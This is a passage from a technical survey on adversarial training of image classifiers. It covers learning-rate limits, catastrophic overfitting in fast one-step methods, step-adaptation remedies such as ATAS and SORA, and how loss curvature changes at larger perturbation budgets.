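Its l2 length is √5 whatever T is. The attacker cannot change the sign of the first coordinate, because ε is below 2, but can reverse every small one. A robust classifier should use the first coordinate and ignore the rest. Let m be the margin under attack, xᵀw − ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), and one update is

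w ← w + ηλ(x − ε · sign(w)), with λ = 1/(1 + exp(m))

We take the sign of a zero weight to be zero, so the first update uses the unaltered example and gives every small coordinate a slightly positive weight, which the attacker can then exploit. The next update pushes each of these weights down by nearly ηλε, far past zero, and the one after that pushes them back up. Each swing is small, but the attacker gains from all q² of them at once.

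A worked case shows the scale. Take ε = 1, T = 65 and η = 1, so that q is 16,900 and the example has about 286 million small coordinates. Applying the update rule gives:

| Update | Each small weight | Margin under attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.5/q | −8,448.5 | about 8,450 |
| 2 | −1 + 1.5/q | −285.6 million | about 286 million |
| 3 | 2.5/q | −42,244.5 | about 42,200 |
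| 65 | 64.5/q | −1.09 million | about 1.09 million |
| 16,900 | −0.5/q | +8,449.5 | practically zero |

Meanwhile, each update increases the weight on the first coordinate by 1 and adds only 1 to the margin. At η = 0.1, the weights follow the same path at a tenth of the scale, and the loss again collapses at update 16,900.

A much lower rate keeps the swings harmless but also slows the first coordinate, and no rate is both stable enough and fast enough. The proof by Feng and Paudice splits the rates into two ranges, which meet at about 0.015 in the worked case. Below that, the first coordinate adds less than 1 to the margin in 65 updates, so the loss stays above 0.31. Above it, the swings keep the loss at 16 or more. The theorem's general constant, log(1 + ε/192), is about 0.005 for ε = 1, a much weaker limit than the proof gives in this case.

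The two theorems are compatible because the training time depends on the dataset. Theorem 3.1 guarantees that training on a given dataset will succeed after some finite time, but that time can exceed a limit chosen in advance, and Theorem 4.2 shows how to construct a dataset for which it does. In the worked case, the limit is 65 updates, and training fails to meet it but succeeds after 16,900.

The loss rises repeatedly because each small weight ends about 2ηλ/q higher after one swing down and one up. Across all q² coordinates, this lowers the margin by about 2ηλ(εq − 1), while the first coordinate raises it by only 2ηλ(2 − ε)², so the loss rises over those two updates. These rises can recur forever even as the loss goes to zero, because λ shrinks and the swings shrink with it. After update 16,900 in the worked case, the rises are far too small to observe.

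By contrast, a high learning rate speeds up standard training on separable data. Feng and Paudice restate an earlier result that the loss may go up and down at a high constant rate, but never rises again after some finite time. Setting the rate in proportion to the number of updates, T, makes the loss after those updates fall roughly as 1/T², instead of the 1/T known for rates up to 1. On the single example above, without an attacker, one update at η = 1 lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.079.

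General bounds for convex functions explain the difference. When the loss is smooth and the rate is not too high, the loss after T updates is at most

L(u) + ‖u‖² / (2ηT)

for any comparison weights u. Let γ be the margin of the best unit-length classifier. Choosing u in its direction with length ln T/γ makes the bound 1/T + (ln T)²/(2γ²ηT), which does not depend on the number of coordinates. For a loss with corners, the corresponding bound applies to the average loss over the run and has an extra term, ηG²/2, where G is the largest gradient length. An l-infinity attacker can add a vector of length ε√d to the gradient when there are d coordinates. In the worked case that length is about 16,900. For a CIFAR-10 picture at 8/255 it is 1.7, and for an MNIST digit at 0.4 it is 11.

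These numbers limit what Theorem 4.2 can explain about image classifiers. Because ε is below 2, T must be at least 33, so the construction has at least 19 million coordinates, whereas an MNIST image has 784. The theorem also covers only constant rates and full-batch gradient descent. It is useful as a proof of principle because it shows that, for any time limit set in advance, the best constant rate can be too slow even with a convex loss, an exact attack and a robust classifier available.

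### What shorter steps guarantee

Some guarantees also favour low rates, even for losses that are not convex. They rely on the fact that the corners of a maximum of smooth curves always point downwards, as in |θ|, not upwards, as in −|θ|.

A function is M-weakly convex if adding (M/2)‖θ‖² to it gives a convex function. Suppose that, for every fixed input, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights changes by at most M per unit change in the weights, as in the smoothness assumptions of Liu and colleagues. Adding (M/2)‖θ‖² then makes the loss on each input convex. The added term is the same for all inputs, and a maximum of convex functions is convex, so the adversarial loss is M-weakly convex. M does not depend on the perturbation budget, although a larger budget can make the corners in the adversarial loss sharper.

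Near a corner, the distance from the current weights θ to a nearby point θ̂ is a better measure of progress than the gradient at θ. The point θ̂ minimises Lε(z) + M‖z − θ‖² over all z. At θ̂, some weighted average of the gradients at the worst inputs has length s = 2M‖θ − θ̂‖. If s is zero, θ is itself stationary, meaning no direction lowers the loss at first order, and if s is small, θ is close to a nearly stationary point.

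In the one-weight model with a budget of 1.2, M is 1.21. Once the weight is cycling at η = 0.001, s stays below 0.003. This small value of s shows that the weight is almost exactly at its optimal value, which the gradient does not show.

A standard argument then bounds s. Each update lowers the minimum value that defines θ̂ by at least ½ηs² − Mη²G², where G again limits the length of the gradient. That value cannot fall below the lowest adversarial loss, so adding up T updates gives

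average of s² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + 2MηG²

Here Δ is the gap between the initial loss and the lowest possible loss. Noise between batches adds its variance σ² to G². The first term shrinks as the number of updates grows, provided the learning rate does not fall too fast, and the second shrinks with the learning rate. With η proportional to 1/√T, both terms shrink like 1/√T, so halving the typical s takes sixteen times as many updates.

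This qualifies Liu and colleagues' conclusion that adversarial training is not guaranteed to converge to a critical point. Under their Theorem 2, gradients at the current weights may not vanish. But under the same assumptions about the loss, the bound on s guarantees that those weights come close to nearly stationary points.

The argument assumes that the attack finds the true worst input. If PGD's loss falls short of the maximum by δ on average, the bound gains a term 4Mδ. This term does not depend on the learning rate η or the number of steps T, so no choice of learning rate can compensate for a weak attack. The argument also assumes a finite M, which ReLU networks do not have because the kinks from their activations can point upwards.

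### From a stationary point to a good model

A stationary point may be a poor model even when a robust solution exists. The one-weight model becomes an example if its weight is split in two.

If we replace θ with a product ab of two weights, as in a network with two linear layers, the output is constant at a = b = 0. The gradient is also zero there, since changing either weight alone leaves the product at zero. This holds for every budget, including zero. The point is a saddle. The loss falls if one weight becomes positive and the other negative, but very slowly at first.

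Start at a = 0.001 and b = −0.001 with a budget of 0.6. Each update multiplies both weights by about 1 + 0.2η, compared with 1 + 0.5η in standard training. The table gives the approximate number of updates until they reach 0.1 and −0.1:

| | η = 0.1 | η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95 | 9,200 |
| Budget of 0.6 | 233 | 23,000 |

Lowering the learning rate is the wrong remedy if the weights have stalled near a point they need to escape. The attacker makes the escape take two and a half times as long, and lowering the rate a hundredfold makes it about a hundred times longer still. Until the weights escape, the run looks as if it has converged.

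Very wide networks are an exception, because in theory a lower learning rate does lead them to a better model. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, proved that adversarial training of a deep ReLU network comes within any chosen tolerance τ of the best robust loss available near the starting weights. A very wide network needs only tiny changes to its weights to fit the data, and over such a small region its output is almost linear in the weights. The loss on each attacked input is then almost convex, so gradient descent can approach the lowest loss in that region. Their proof uses a learning rate proportional to τ and a number of updates that grows as 1/τ².

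The theorem has several conditions:

- The hidden layers must have a width of at least order R⁹H¹⁶/τ⁷, where H is the number of trained layers and R sets the size of the region around the starting weights. Halving τ makes this 128 times larger.
- After each update, training returns any weights that have left the region. For two-layer networks with smooth activations, Gao and colleagues prove a version without this step.
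- All inputs, attacked or not, have length 1. This rules out the enormous attacked inputs in Feng and Paudice's construction.
- The guarantee applies to the best weights reached during the run, which need not be the last, and to the attack used in training. A network trained on FGSM examples gets a guarantee against FGSM only.

The theorem also assumes that the attacker can never move two examples with different labels to the same point, so it covers only budgets too small for the classes to overlap. Within that limit, the budget affects the required width through R, the distance from the starting weights to a robust classifier. If a larger budget doubles R, the required width rises by a factor of 512.

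Gao and colleagues need a separate argument to show that a classifier with a low robust loss exists near the starting weights. That argument generally requires a network width exponential in the number of input coordinates, so they treat it as qualitative guidance. They also prove that robustness requires more capacity. A family of models that can robustly fit any n examples with d coordinates must have a VC dimension (the largest number of points it can label in every possible way) of at least order nd, whereas order n log n is enough to fit n unaltered examples.

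## How the loss surface shifts between epochs

If the attack always finds the worst input, the adversarial loss depends only on the weights, so the loss surface stays the same between epochs. Each weight update changes which inputs are worst, so training computes the next gradient on different altered inputs. With an inexact attack, the quantity that training lowers can also drift away from the adversarial loss, and at large budgets this drift can destroy a model's robustness within an epoch.

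### A fixed loss and changing inputs

Let θₜ be the weights at update t, and δᵢᵗ the worst change to image i at those weights. Training holds the altered images fixed and takes one step to lower

Fₜ(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(θ, xᵢ + δᵢᵗ, yᵢ)

The adversarial loss Lε uses the worst input at every weight setting, so Fₜ(θ), the loss on the examples found at θₜ, never exceeds Lε(θ) and equals it at θₜ. The next update replaces Fₜ with Fₜ₊₁, which equals Lε at the new weights. Feng and Paudice describe the loss on these changing examples as time-varying.

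The one-weight model shows how misleading an old Fₜ can be. Just to the right of θ = 0, the worst input is 1 + ε. Suppose training keeps that input fixed while the weight moves to −1:

| | ε = 0.6 | ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the start | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Loss at θ = −1 on the old worst input | 0.184 | 0.105 |
| Adversarial loss at θ = −1 | 0.513 | 0.798 |

With the smaller budget, the move lowers the adversarial loss, but by less than it lowers the loss on the old input. With the larger budget, the move raises the adversarial loss, even though the loss on the old input falls steeply.

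Under the smoothness assumptions of Liu and colleagues, after the weights have moved a distance r, the loss on the old worst-case inputs understates the adversarial loss by at most 2εCr. At the old weights, the new worst-case input has a loss no higher than that of the old one. For each unit the weights move, the difference between the two losses can grow by at most C times the distance between the inputs, which is at most 2ε. This bound grows with both the budget and the step length, which is another reason why training with a large budget works only at low learning rates.

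### How far the worst inputs actually move

An input can move by at most 2ε, but how far it actually moves seems to depend on the direction in which the weights change. In Liu and colleagues' similarity test, the perturbations changed much more when the weights moved along the most curved direction than when they moved along a random one. PGD's random starting points cannot explain this difference, because they affected both measurements equally, and the variance across the four repetitions was below 0.005.

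Near a smooth minimum, the gradient in each direction of curvature is the curvature multiplied by the distance from the minimum, so training steps favour the most curved directions, unlike random displacements. The altered inputs therefore probably change more during training than the random displacements suggest, although the test did not compare the weights at consecutive updates or epochs.

Indirect evidence suggests that the loss surface changes only to a limited extent over a whole epoch. ATTA, a fast training method, stores each image's perturbation and starts from it in the next epoch. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had 42.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. ATTA took only one new gradient step per image, so this result would be surprising if an epoch of updates made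 the old perturbations useless. But ATTA also resets the perturbations every few epochs, and the comparison does not measure how quickly they become less effective at larger budgets.

Feng and Paudice tested whether changing inputs alone make adversarial training behave differently from standard training. They trained networks on all of CIFAR-10 at every update and tracked the sharpness, which is the strongest curvature of the loss in any weight direction. In standard training, the sharpness usually rose and then hovered around a level set by the learning rate. In adversarial training, it rose and then tended to fall. They then replaced the attack with small random changes to the images, using new ones at every update. The sharpness behaved much as in standard training, so changing the inputs does not by itself explain the difference.

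The control covers only sharpness, and random perturbations affect the loss far less than an attack does. In a linear model with n coordinates and weights of similar size, an attack shifts the output in proportion to n, while random signs of the same size typically shift it in proportion to √n. For a CIFAR-10 image, the random shift is about 55 times smaller. The experiment therefore rules out replacing the inputs alone as the cause, but it does not rule out changes in the loss as large as those an attack produces. Perturbations computed against a different network would be a stricter test, because many of them would raise the loss without changing in response to the weights being trained.

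### When the attack misses the worst input

An inexact attack finds a loss somewhat below the true maximum. Let gap(θ) be the shortfall at weights θ, averaged over the data. The training log then records

measured loss(θ) = Lε(θ) − gap(θ)

The measured loss can fall because the model becomes more robust or because the attack becomes worse at finding the model's mistakes, and the training log looks the same in both cases. The gap between the measured loss and the true worst-case loss depends on the weights, so it can change greatly during training even when the perturbation budget and attack settings stay fixed. Weight updates are computed with the altered inputs held fixed, so they don't directly optimise for a wider gap. But the model stops training on inputs that the attack no longer finds, and it can get worse on them without affecting the measured loss.

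Weak attacks are tempting because they make training faster. Huang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in 1.23 hours with ten steps of PGD and in 0.22 hours with a single step from a random starting point. For a wider, 28-layer network (WideResNet-28-10), the times were 8.49 and 1.67 hours. The single-step method, FGSM-RS, comes from *Fast is better than free* by Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020). At 8/255, it gave the smaller network 43.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 46.0% from PGD training. The wider network trained with FGSM-RS had 80.2% clean accuracy but 0.01% accuracy against ten steps of PGD.

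### Catastrophic overfitting step by step

The result on the wider network is an example of catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against PGD suddenly falls to nearly zero during training while accuracy against the one-step training attack stays high or even rises. The FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues had ended in the same state. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, and Huang and colleagues both examined the loss around training images as the collapse developed. Their observations fit together as follows:

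1. Early in training, the loss is close to linear in the input. One step along the gradient's sign finds nearly the worst input, and accuracy against FGSM matches accuracy against PGD.
2. The one-step examples lie mostly near the edge of the budget. Training lowers the loss there but uses few inputs from closer to the original image, and the decision boundary begins to bend around the original and the altered image.
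3. The bend deepens until the model misclassifies inputs inside it. The highest loss now lies between the original image and the point where the one-step attack lands.
4. The attack steps over this peak and can land on an input with a lower loss than the original image. Training on such examples distorts the surface further.
5. PGD takes smaller steps and finds the peak, so accuracy against it collapses. FGSM accuracy can rise above clean accuracy, because the altered images have become easier than the originals.

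Teymourian and colleagues confirmed the bend by testing a collapsed model, trained at 8/255, with FGSM steps of different lengths. Its accuracy dropped sharply for steps of 2/255 but stayed high for steps of 6/255. On a nearly linear surface, the shorter step would have done less damage than the longer one. They call this pattern epsilon overfitting because the model does well only at certain perturbation sizes.

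The collapse is usually very fast. In one run that Teymourian and colleagues followed batch by batch, the input gradients before and after the attack step began to point in different directions at batch 3,775. The accuracies against FGSM and PGD did not visibly separate until about batch 3,825.

Some images are more likely than others to trigger the collapse. Huang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ranked the images by the average length of their input gradients, and trained new networks on subsets. When they lengthened the attack step, the networks trained on images with large gradients collapsed first. On a network trained on all the images, the loss surface also became distorted first around the 10% with the largest gradients, with the loss peaking in the middle of the budget. Wong and colleagues had observed that the collapse affects every image. The two findings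 are compatible if the distortion begins around the most sensitive images and then spreads to the others through the weights they share.

### Why larger budgets bring it on

A simple curve shows how the same surface can be harmless at one budget and defeat FGSM at another. Suppose that the loss along the attack direction first rises with slope g, and that the slope then falls at a constant rate κ. At distance s from the original image, the loss has changed by

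gs − ½κs²

The loss along the line peaks at s = g/κ, but FGSM always steps to s = ε. If ε is below g/κ, FGSM finds the point with the highest loss that the budget allows on the line. Between g/κ and 2g/κ, it overshoots the peak and underestimates the worst-case loss. Above 2g/κ, it lands on an input with a lower loss than the original.

For example, let the initial slope be 0.1 per 1/255 and let it fall by 0.0125 with each further 1/255. The peak is then at 8/255:

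| Budget | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in loss at the FGSM point | +0.40 | +0.30 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Highest rise on the line | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.40 |

FGSM stays accurate only if the curvature κ along its single step is at most g/ε, so doubling the budget ε halves the maximum allowable curvature. PGD is less sensitive to curvature because the gradient only has to remain informative over one short step at a time.

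A larger slope g alone would move the curve's peak outwards and make FGSM more reliable. So if sensitive images (those with large gradients) collapse first, their curvature must increase faster than their slope.

Lengthening the attack step has a similar effect to raising the budget. At a fixed budget of 8/255, Huang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with random starts and a step of 10/255 without a collapse, but a step of 14/255 caused one. A longer step makes the attack stronger and the model more robust until the collapse occurs, so shortening the step is not a good remedy.

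In *Fast Adversarial Training with Smooth Convergence*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) raised the budget to 16/255 and trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 three times with each of three fast methods. All three methods had worked at 8/255, but at 16/255 they only postponed collapse. FGSM-RS collapsed between about epochs 5 and 20, and FGSM-MEP, which starts each attack from an accumulated history of earlier perturbations, collapsed between epochs 10 and 15. GradAlign, which penalises changes in the input gradient within the budget, lasted until epochs 40 to 65.

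### Keeping the surface straight

GradAlign comes from *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* by Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020). It adds to the training loss the penalty

1 − cos( ∇ₓℓ(θ, x), ∇ₓℓ(θ, x + η) )

where η is a random change within the budget and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The penalty is zero when both gradients point the same way, as they would on a surface that is linear in the input. It therefore addresses the bending directly, but training has to differentiate through an input gradient, which is slow and needs a lot of memory. In Huang and colleagues' comparison at 8/255, GradAlign prevented the collapse of the wider network but reached only 39.4% under AutoAttack, compared with 51.3% for PGD training. Clean accuracy was also lower, at 75.8% compared with 85.0%, perhaps because the penalty restricts the network too much.

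Random starts are a precaution that takes less computation. In FGSM-RS, the attack starts at a random point within the budget, takes one step, and moves back inside the budget if that step went outside it. Successive attacks on the same image therefore end at different points, so the network is less able to fit one particular perturbation. *Make Some Noise*, by de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), increased the size of the random perturbation and removed the return to the budget. The resulting method, N-FGSM, can train on inputs outside the budget, so its objective is no longer exactly the adversarial loss at ε.

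The benefit of extra noise depends on the data. Teymourian and colleagues trained the same type of network with N-FGSM at 8/255 on two datasets. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the network reached 49.4% accuracy on clean images and 15.5% under AutoAttack. On PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, it reached 74.9% and 1.9%. They searched for better settings of the existing fast methods but found none that worked well on PathMNIST without a significant loss on other datasets. A budget of 8/255 can therefore be too large for a one-step method on one dataset but not on another.

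### Jumps in the loss from one epoch to the next

Zhao and colleagues found in their training log that, when the collapse occurred, the adversarial training loss measured with the one-step attack dropped sharply from one epoch to the next, while the loss on clean images changed only slightly. Accuracy against PGD fell at the same time. Judged by the training loss alone, the collapse would have looked like sudden progress. The measured loss fell because the one-step attack had begun to miss the worst inputs, but the worst-case loss had not fallen.

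Some runs recovered from the collapse. After a period of irregular fluctuation, both losses rose rapidly, clean accuracy dropped and accuracy against attacks returned, sometimes only until the next collapse. Because training can move away from the collapsed weights, a run's result depends on the epoch at which the experimenter stops it.

The remedy, ConvergeSmooth, penalises large changes in the loss between epochs. Let u be the average clean loss in the previous epoch and u′ the average loss on altered images in that epoch. If the clean loss of the current batch, ℓ, differs from u by more than a threshold γ, training adds

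w₁|ℓ′ − u′| + w₂|ℓ − u|

where ℓ′ is the batch's loss on altered images and w₁ and w₂ set the strength of the two penalties. The threshold follows the change in average clean loss between the two preceding epochs, but stays between 0.02 and 0.03 on CIFAR-10. With a threshold of zero, the penalty would apply to every deviation and could stop the network from learning. With a very high threshold, it would never apply. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the collapse returned when the upper limit exceeded 0.09.

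In Zhao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100 at 12/255, all three runs were stable with w₁ = 0, so penalising the clean loss alone was enough, even though the loss on altered images has the largest jump. Lowering w₂ from 1 to 0.7 made training unstable. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger dataset, w₁ had to be above zero. The jumps may therefore be a symptom of the bending surface, and the penalty may work by slowing change across the whole network.

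A second method supports this interpretation. Its penalty depends on the distance between the current weights and the average of earlier ones, not on the losses. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, it raised the accuracy of FGSM-RS under AutoAttack from 14.8% to 17.1%. The batch-wise loss penalty raised it to 19.4%, and training took 75 minutes, compared with 67 for plain FGSM-RS and 370 for PGD training.

These percentages are averages over the best model from each of three runs. The 14.8% for FGSM-RS therefore comes from models saved before the collapse, and the final models could be far worse. Huang and colleagues object to relying on saved models in fast training, because finding the best one requires repeated PGD tests and a model saved early is far from fully trained.

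### Adapting the attack step

Huang and colleagues' own method, ATAS, gives each image its own attack step. It keeps a running average v of the squared length of the image's input gradient and sets the step to

α = γ / (c + √v)

Here γ is a constant that scales the step, unrelated to Zhao and colleagues' threshold, and c prevents very long steps. On CIFAR-10, γ/c is 16/255, so an image with √v = c gets a step of 8/255. An image with a larger gradient gets a shorter step, which is less likely to jump over a peak. ATAS also begins each attack from the perturbation of the previous epoch, so even short steps can reach the edge of the budget over several epochs. The adaptation adds almost no computation because the attack already computes the input gradient.

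In a separate test, Huang and colleagues added only the adaptive step to FGSM-RS on the wider network. Training no longer collapsed, even though the average step was 10.8/255, longer than the fixed 8/255 step in the run that collapsed. The collapse therefore comes from long steps on particular images rather than from the average step length.

The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with the same budget in training and testing. B-MEP is FGSM-MEP with Zhao and colleagues' batch-wise penalty added.

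| Method | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 43.0 | | | 14.8 |
| GradAlign | 43.4 | 23.8 | 21.7 | 17.0 |
| ATAS | 45.4 | | 30.6 | 21.1 |
| B-MEP | | 39.2 | 33.3 | 23.7 |
| PGD training | 46.0 | | | 26.3 |

Huang and colleagues measured all the values at 8/255 and for ATAS, and Zhao and colleagues measured the rest. GradAlign's sudden drop between 8/255 and 10/255 is therefore partly due to the two groups using different training schedules and choosing the final model differently. At 16/255, the two newer methods close much of the gap between FGSM-RS and PGD training. But even PGD training is far less robust at 16/255 than at 8/255, so catastrophic overfitting explains only part of the robustness lost at larger budgets.

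The choice of test attack also affects how the methods compare. When Zhao and colleagues applied their penalty to individual images instead of batches, FGSM-MEP reached 32.7% against 50 steps of PGD at 16/255, slightly below PGD training's 33.9%. Under AutoAttack, the same model reached 17.7% and PGD training 26.3%, so much of FGSM-MEP's apparent robustness came from the weakness of the PGD test.

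### SORA and early warning

Teymourian and colleagues use the bending of the surface both to predict the collapse and to choose the step. Their warning signal, PertAlign, is the cosine between the input gradient before the attack step and the input gradient at the altered image. Training computes the first gradient for the attack, and it can obtain the second while computing the weight update, so the signal is almost free. For a short step of length factor α in direction v, they derive

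1 − PertAlign ≈ ½α²‖h⊥‖²

where h is the change in the gradient per unit of α, divided by the gradient's length, and h⊥ is the part of h at right angles to the gradient. With the same curvature, doubling a short step quadruples the misalignment.

Their training method, SORA, estimates where the loss peaks along the attack direction. Let r be the slope in that direction after the attack step, divided by the slope before it. The estimate is

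α* = α₀ / (1 − r)

In the earlier example, a step of 4/255 halves the slope, so r is 0.5. With α₀ = 4/255, the formula gives 8/255, which is where the peak is. SORA fixes α₀ at 0.02, averages r over recent batches and caps α* at 2ε. It then draws a separate random step between zero and α* for each coordinate.

SORA does not project the altered image back to within the budget ε. Its random start can change a coordinate by up to ε and its step can add up to 2ε, so some training inputs can lie 3ε from the original. As with N-FGSM, part of the gain may come from training on perturbations larger than the stated budget. An ablation on PathMNIST is consistent with this, as limiting the step size lowered accuracy against ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 34.1%.

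The other ablations on PathMNIST separate two possible causes of SORA's success. Removing the estimate of the best step cut accuracy against PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random draw for each coordinate cut it only to 45.4%. On this dataset, adapting the step length mattered far more than varying it between coordinates, although variety is central to the idea of epsilon overfitting.

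At a perturbation budget of 8/255, SORA had 35.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on PathMNIST, where N-FGSM had almost none, and 18.6% on ImageNet-100. SORA used its maximum step size for almost all of its training on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the loss surface was straight enough that the step size did not need to be adapted. Teymourian and colleagues' main results are at 8/255, so they provide little evidence about the larger budgets at which the other fast methods fail on CIFAR-10.

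### Apparent robustness at an impossible budget

PGD can leave a large gap too, if its steps are too coarse for the surface that training has produced. The clearest case is the MNIST model that Shaeiri and colleagues trained at 0.5. Its robust accuracy fell from about 80% to 30%, and then to between 14% and 20%, under stronger attacks. Judging by its training log, the run had converged to a good solution, with a final loss of 0.6. But the true adversarial loss at this budget cannot be below about 2.30, so the training attack underestimated it by at least 1.7.

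Even 14% overstates the model's robust accuracy, because the attacker can turn every digit into the same grey image. The model gives that image a single label, so its true robust accuracy cannot exceed 11.35%, the share of the most common digit in the test set. The strongest attack therefore still missed some of the model's errors. The attack multiplied the input gradient by 50,000 at every step, which suggests that the gradients had become extremely small.

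The model trained at 0.4 passed the same tests. Neither of the stronger attacks lowered its robust accuracy significantly, and plots of its loss around test images did not show the abrupt jumps that Shaeiri and colleagues saw at 0.5. This makes the good result at 0.4 much more credible than the one at 0.5, although both runs looked successful in their training logs.

Retraining at 0.5 with a finer attack, 200 PGD steps of 0.005, narrowed the gap but did not close it. Accuracy against that attack was 30%, and the coarser original attack could now fool the model too. Training at 0.5 should fail completely if the attack is accurate enough, as Shaeiri and colleagues expect. An experimenter can therefore check a training attack on MNIST by training at this impossible budget. If the loss settles clearly below 2.30, the attack is missing the worst inputs.

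## Curvature of the loss at large budgets

A learning rate that works on a gently curved loss can be too high on a strongly curved one. If a larger perturbation budget makes the adversarial loss more curved, that would help explain why training at large budgets works only with lower learning rates. Measurements have given conflicting results on whether curvature increases with the budget, and the usual measure of curvature doesn't account for how the worst inputs change with the weights.

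### The Hessian and the 2/η limit

The matrix of second derivatives H, which gave the curvature along a straight line between two weight settings, is called the Hessian. The curvature along a unit vector v in weight space is vᵀHv. The sharpness is the highest curvature in any direction, which equals the largest eigenvalue of H.

A quadratic loss with one weight, L(θ) = ½λθ², shows why sharpness limits the learning rate. Its slope is λθ and its curvature is λ everywhere, so one step of gradient descent gives

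θ ← θ − ηλθ = (1 − ηλ)θ

Each update multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ, so the weight approaches the minimum at zero only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires λ to be below 2/η. At η = 0.1 the limit is 20. With λ = 15 the factor is −0.5, so each update overshoots the minimum but halves the distance to it. With λ = 21 the factor is −1.1, and after 50 updates the weight is 117 times as far from the minimum as at the start.

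A quadratic loss with many weights splits into one such problem per eigenvector of H. The most curved direction becomes unstable first, so descent is stable only if the sharpness is below 2/η. Momentum raises this limit to 3.8/η if each update carries over 0.9 of the previous step.

Cohen and colleagues, whose 2021 results Feng and Paudice summarise, found that standard training of neural networks with full-batch gradient descent has two stages. The sharpness first rises steadily until it reaches 2/η, then hovers there. In this second stage, which they named the edge of stability, the loss goes up and down between updates but still falls over longer periods. Unlike on the quadratic, training does not diverge, because the curvature of a network's loss changes as the weights move.

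### Curvature with the worst inputs held fixed

Researchers usually compute the Hessian of the adversarial loss with the adversarial examples held fixed. Feng and Paudice follow this convention because differentiating through the attack takes too much computation. They list Liu and colleagues and Sitawarin and colleagues among those who do the same.

The convention of holding the adversarial examples fixed never overestimates the curvature of the adversarial loss, provided the attack finds the true worst inputs. The adversarial loss is then at least as large as the loss on the fixed examples for any weights, and the two are equal at the current weights. The adversarial loss minus the fixed-example loss is therefore at its minimum there, and a function cannot curve downwards at its minimum. So if the adversarial loss has second derivatives at the current weights, its curvature in every direction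 is at least that of the loss on the fixed examples.

The gap is unlimited at a corner. In the one-weight model with a budget of 1.2, the curvature on the fixed worst input is 1.21 just to the right of θ = 0 and 0.01 just to the left. Both are far below the stability limit of 2/η = 20 for η = 0.1, yet the weight cycles around zero forever. A sharpness below 2/η therefore does not guarantee stable adversarial training.

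### Sharper minima at larger budgets

Liu and colleagues estimated the 20 largest Hessian eigenvalues of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with budgets from zero to 8/255. They used power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the Hessian until it aligns with the most curved direction. The eigenvalues rose consistently with the budget. They also rose in LeNets trained on MNIST with budgets up to 0.4, which are more relevant here because only they were trained with large budgets.

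A loss can have larger second derivatives only because its values are larger, so Liu and colleagues also divided the eigenvalues by the average loss at randomly drawn weights. The ranking stayed the same, but this was a weak test. On CIFAR-10 the average loss was 2.3034 without an attack and 2.3071 at 8/255, so the division changed the comparison by less than 0.2%.

Some of the extra curvature at larger budgets may also reflect lower confidence on the attacked images, because cross-entropy curves less when the model is confident. With two classes, its curvature with respect to the difference between the class scores is p(1 − p), where p is the probability assigned to the correct class. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Standard training ends with most training images classified confidently, while training at a larger budget ends at a higher loss.

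The other explanation is the scale of the weights. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured a largest eigenvalue of 1,990 for an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Doubling the network's weights lowered it to 505 and halving them raised it to 7,936, and neither change affected robustness. When the weights are twice as large, a step must be twice as long to have the same effect, so the second derivatives shrink by a factor of about four. The raw eigenvalue still matters for a given learning rate, because gradient descent moves the actual weights, but a higher eigenvalue alone does not show that the larger budget led to a different kind of solution.

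Liu and colleagues found another difference that does not depend on second derivatives. They trained pairs of networks from different starting weights, then searched for a curved path between each pair along which the loss stayed low. They easily found one with standard training or a small budget, but at larger budgets the best path they found crossed regions of higher loss. A better path may exist, but the result is consistent with good solutions being harder to reach from one another at larger budgets.

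### A theorem about logistic regression

Theorem 3 of Liu and colleagues, which covers binary logistic regression, gives a possible reason for the rise in curvature. According to the theorem, if the data are linearly separable under attack at a budget ε̂, raising the budget towards ε̂ never lowers the curvature in any direction.

The proof fixes the dual norm of the weight vector w at 1, on the grounds that rescaling w does not change the predicted labels. The adversarial loss on one example is then log(1 + exp(ε − m)), where m = y·wᵀx is the margin. Differentiating twice gives the Hessian as the average over the data of

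s(m − ε) · xxᵀ, with s(z) = exp(z) / (1 + exp(z))²

The function s peaks at z = 0. If every margin m is at least ε̂, raising ε moves m − ε closer to zero, so every term in the average grows.

The proof assumes more than the theorem states. It requires the weights at which the curvature is measured to separate every example by at least ε̂, but separable data guarantee only that some such weights exist. More seriously, the proof fixes ‖w‖ before differentiating, which treats the attacker's contribution, ε‖w‖, as a constant even though it changes with the weights during training.

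The one-weight model shows how much this matters. At θ = −1 the norm is 1 and the margin is 1, so the conditions hold for every budget up to 1:

| Curvature at θ = −1 | ε = 0 | ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Formula in the proof | 0.197 | 0.240 |
| Adversarial loss | 0.197 | 0.038 |

The true curvature falls to a fifth of its original value because the attacker shrinks the input from 1 to 0.4, and the curvature depends on the square of the input. With more coordinates, the term ε‖w‖ can also add curvature in some directions, so there is no general rule for whether the curvature rises or falls.

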